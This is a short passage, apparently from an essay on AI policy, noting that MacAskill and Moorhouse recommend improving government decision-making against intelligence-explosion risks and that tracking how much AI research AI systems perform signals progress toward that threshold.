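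Some work serves both concerns. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend improving how governments make decisions in general, because this would help with almost any problem an intelligence explosion might bring. Measuring how much AI research is done by AI systems tracks progress towards the threshold that matters most to people who fear an intelligence explosion, and each new figure a company publishes gives investors, workers and voters a reason to revise their expectations.
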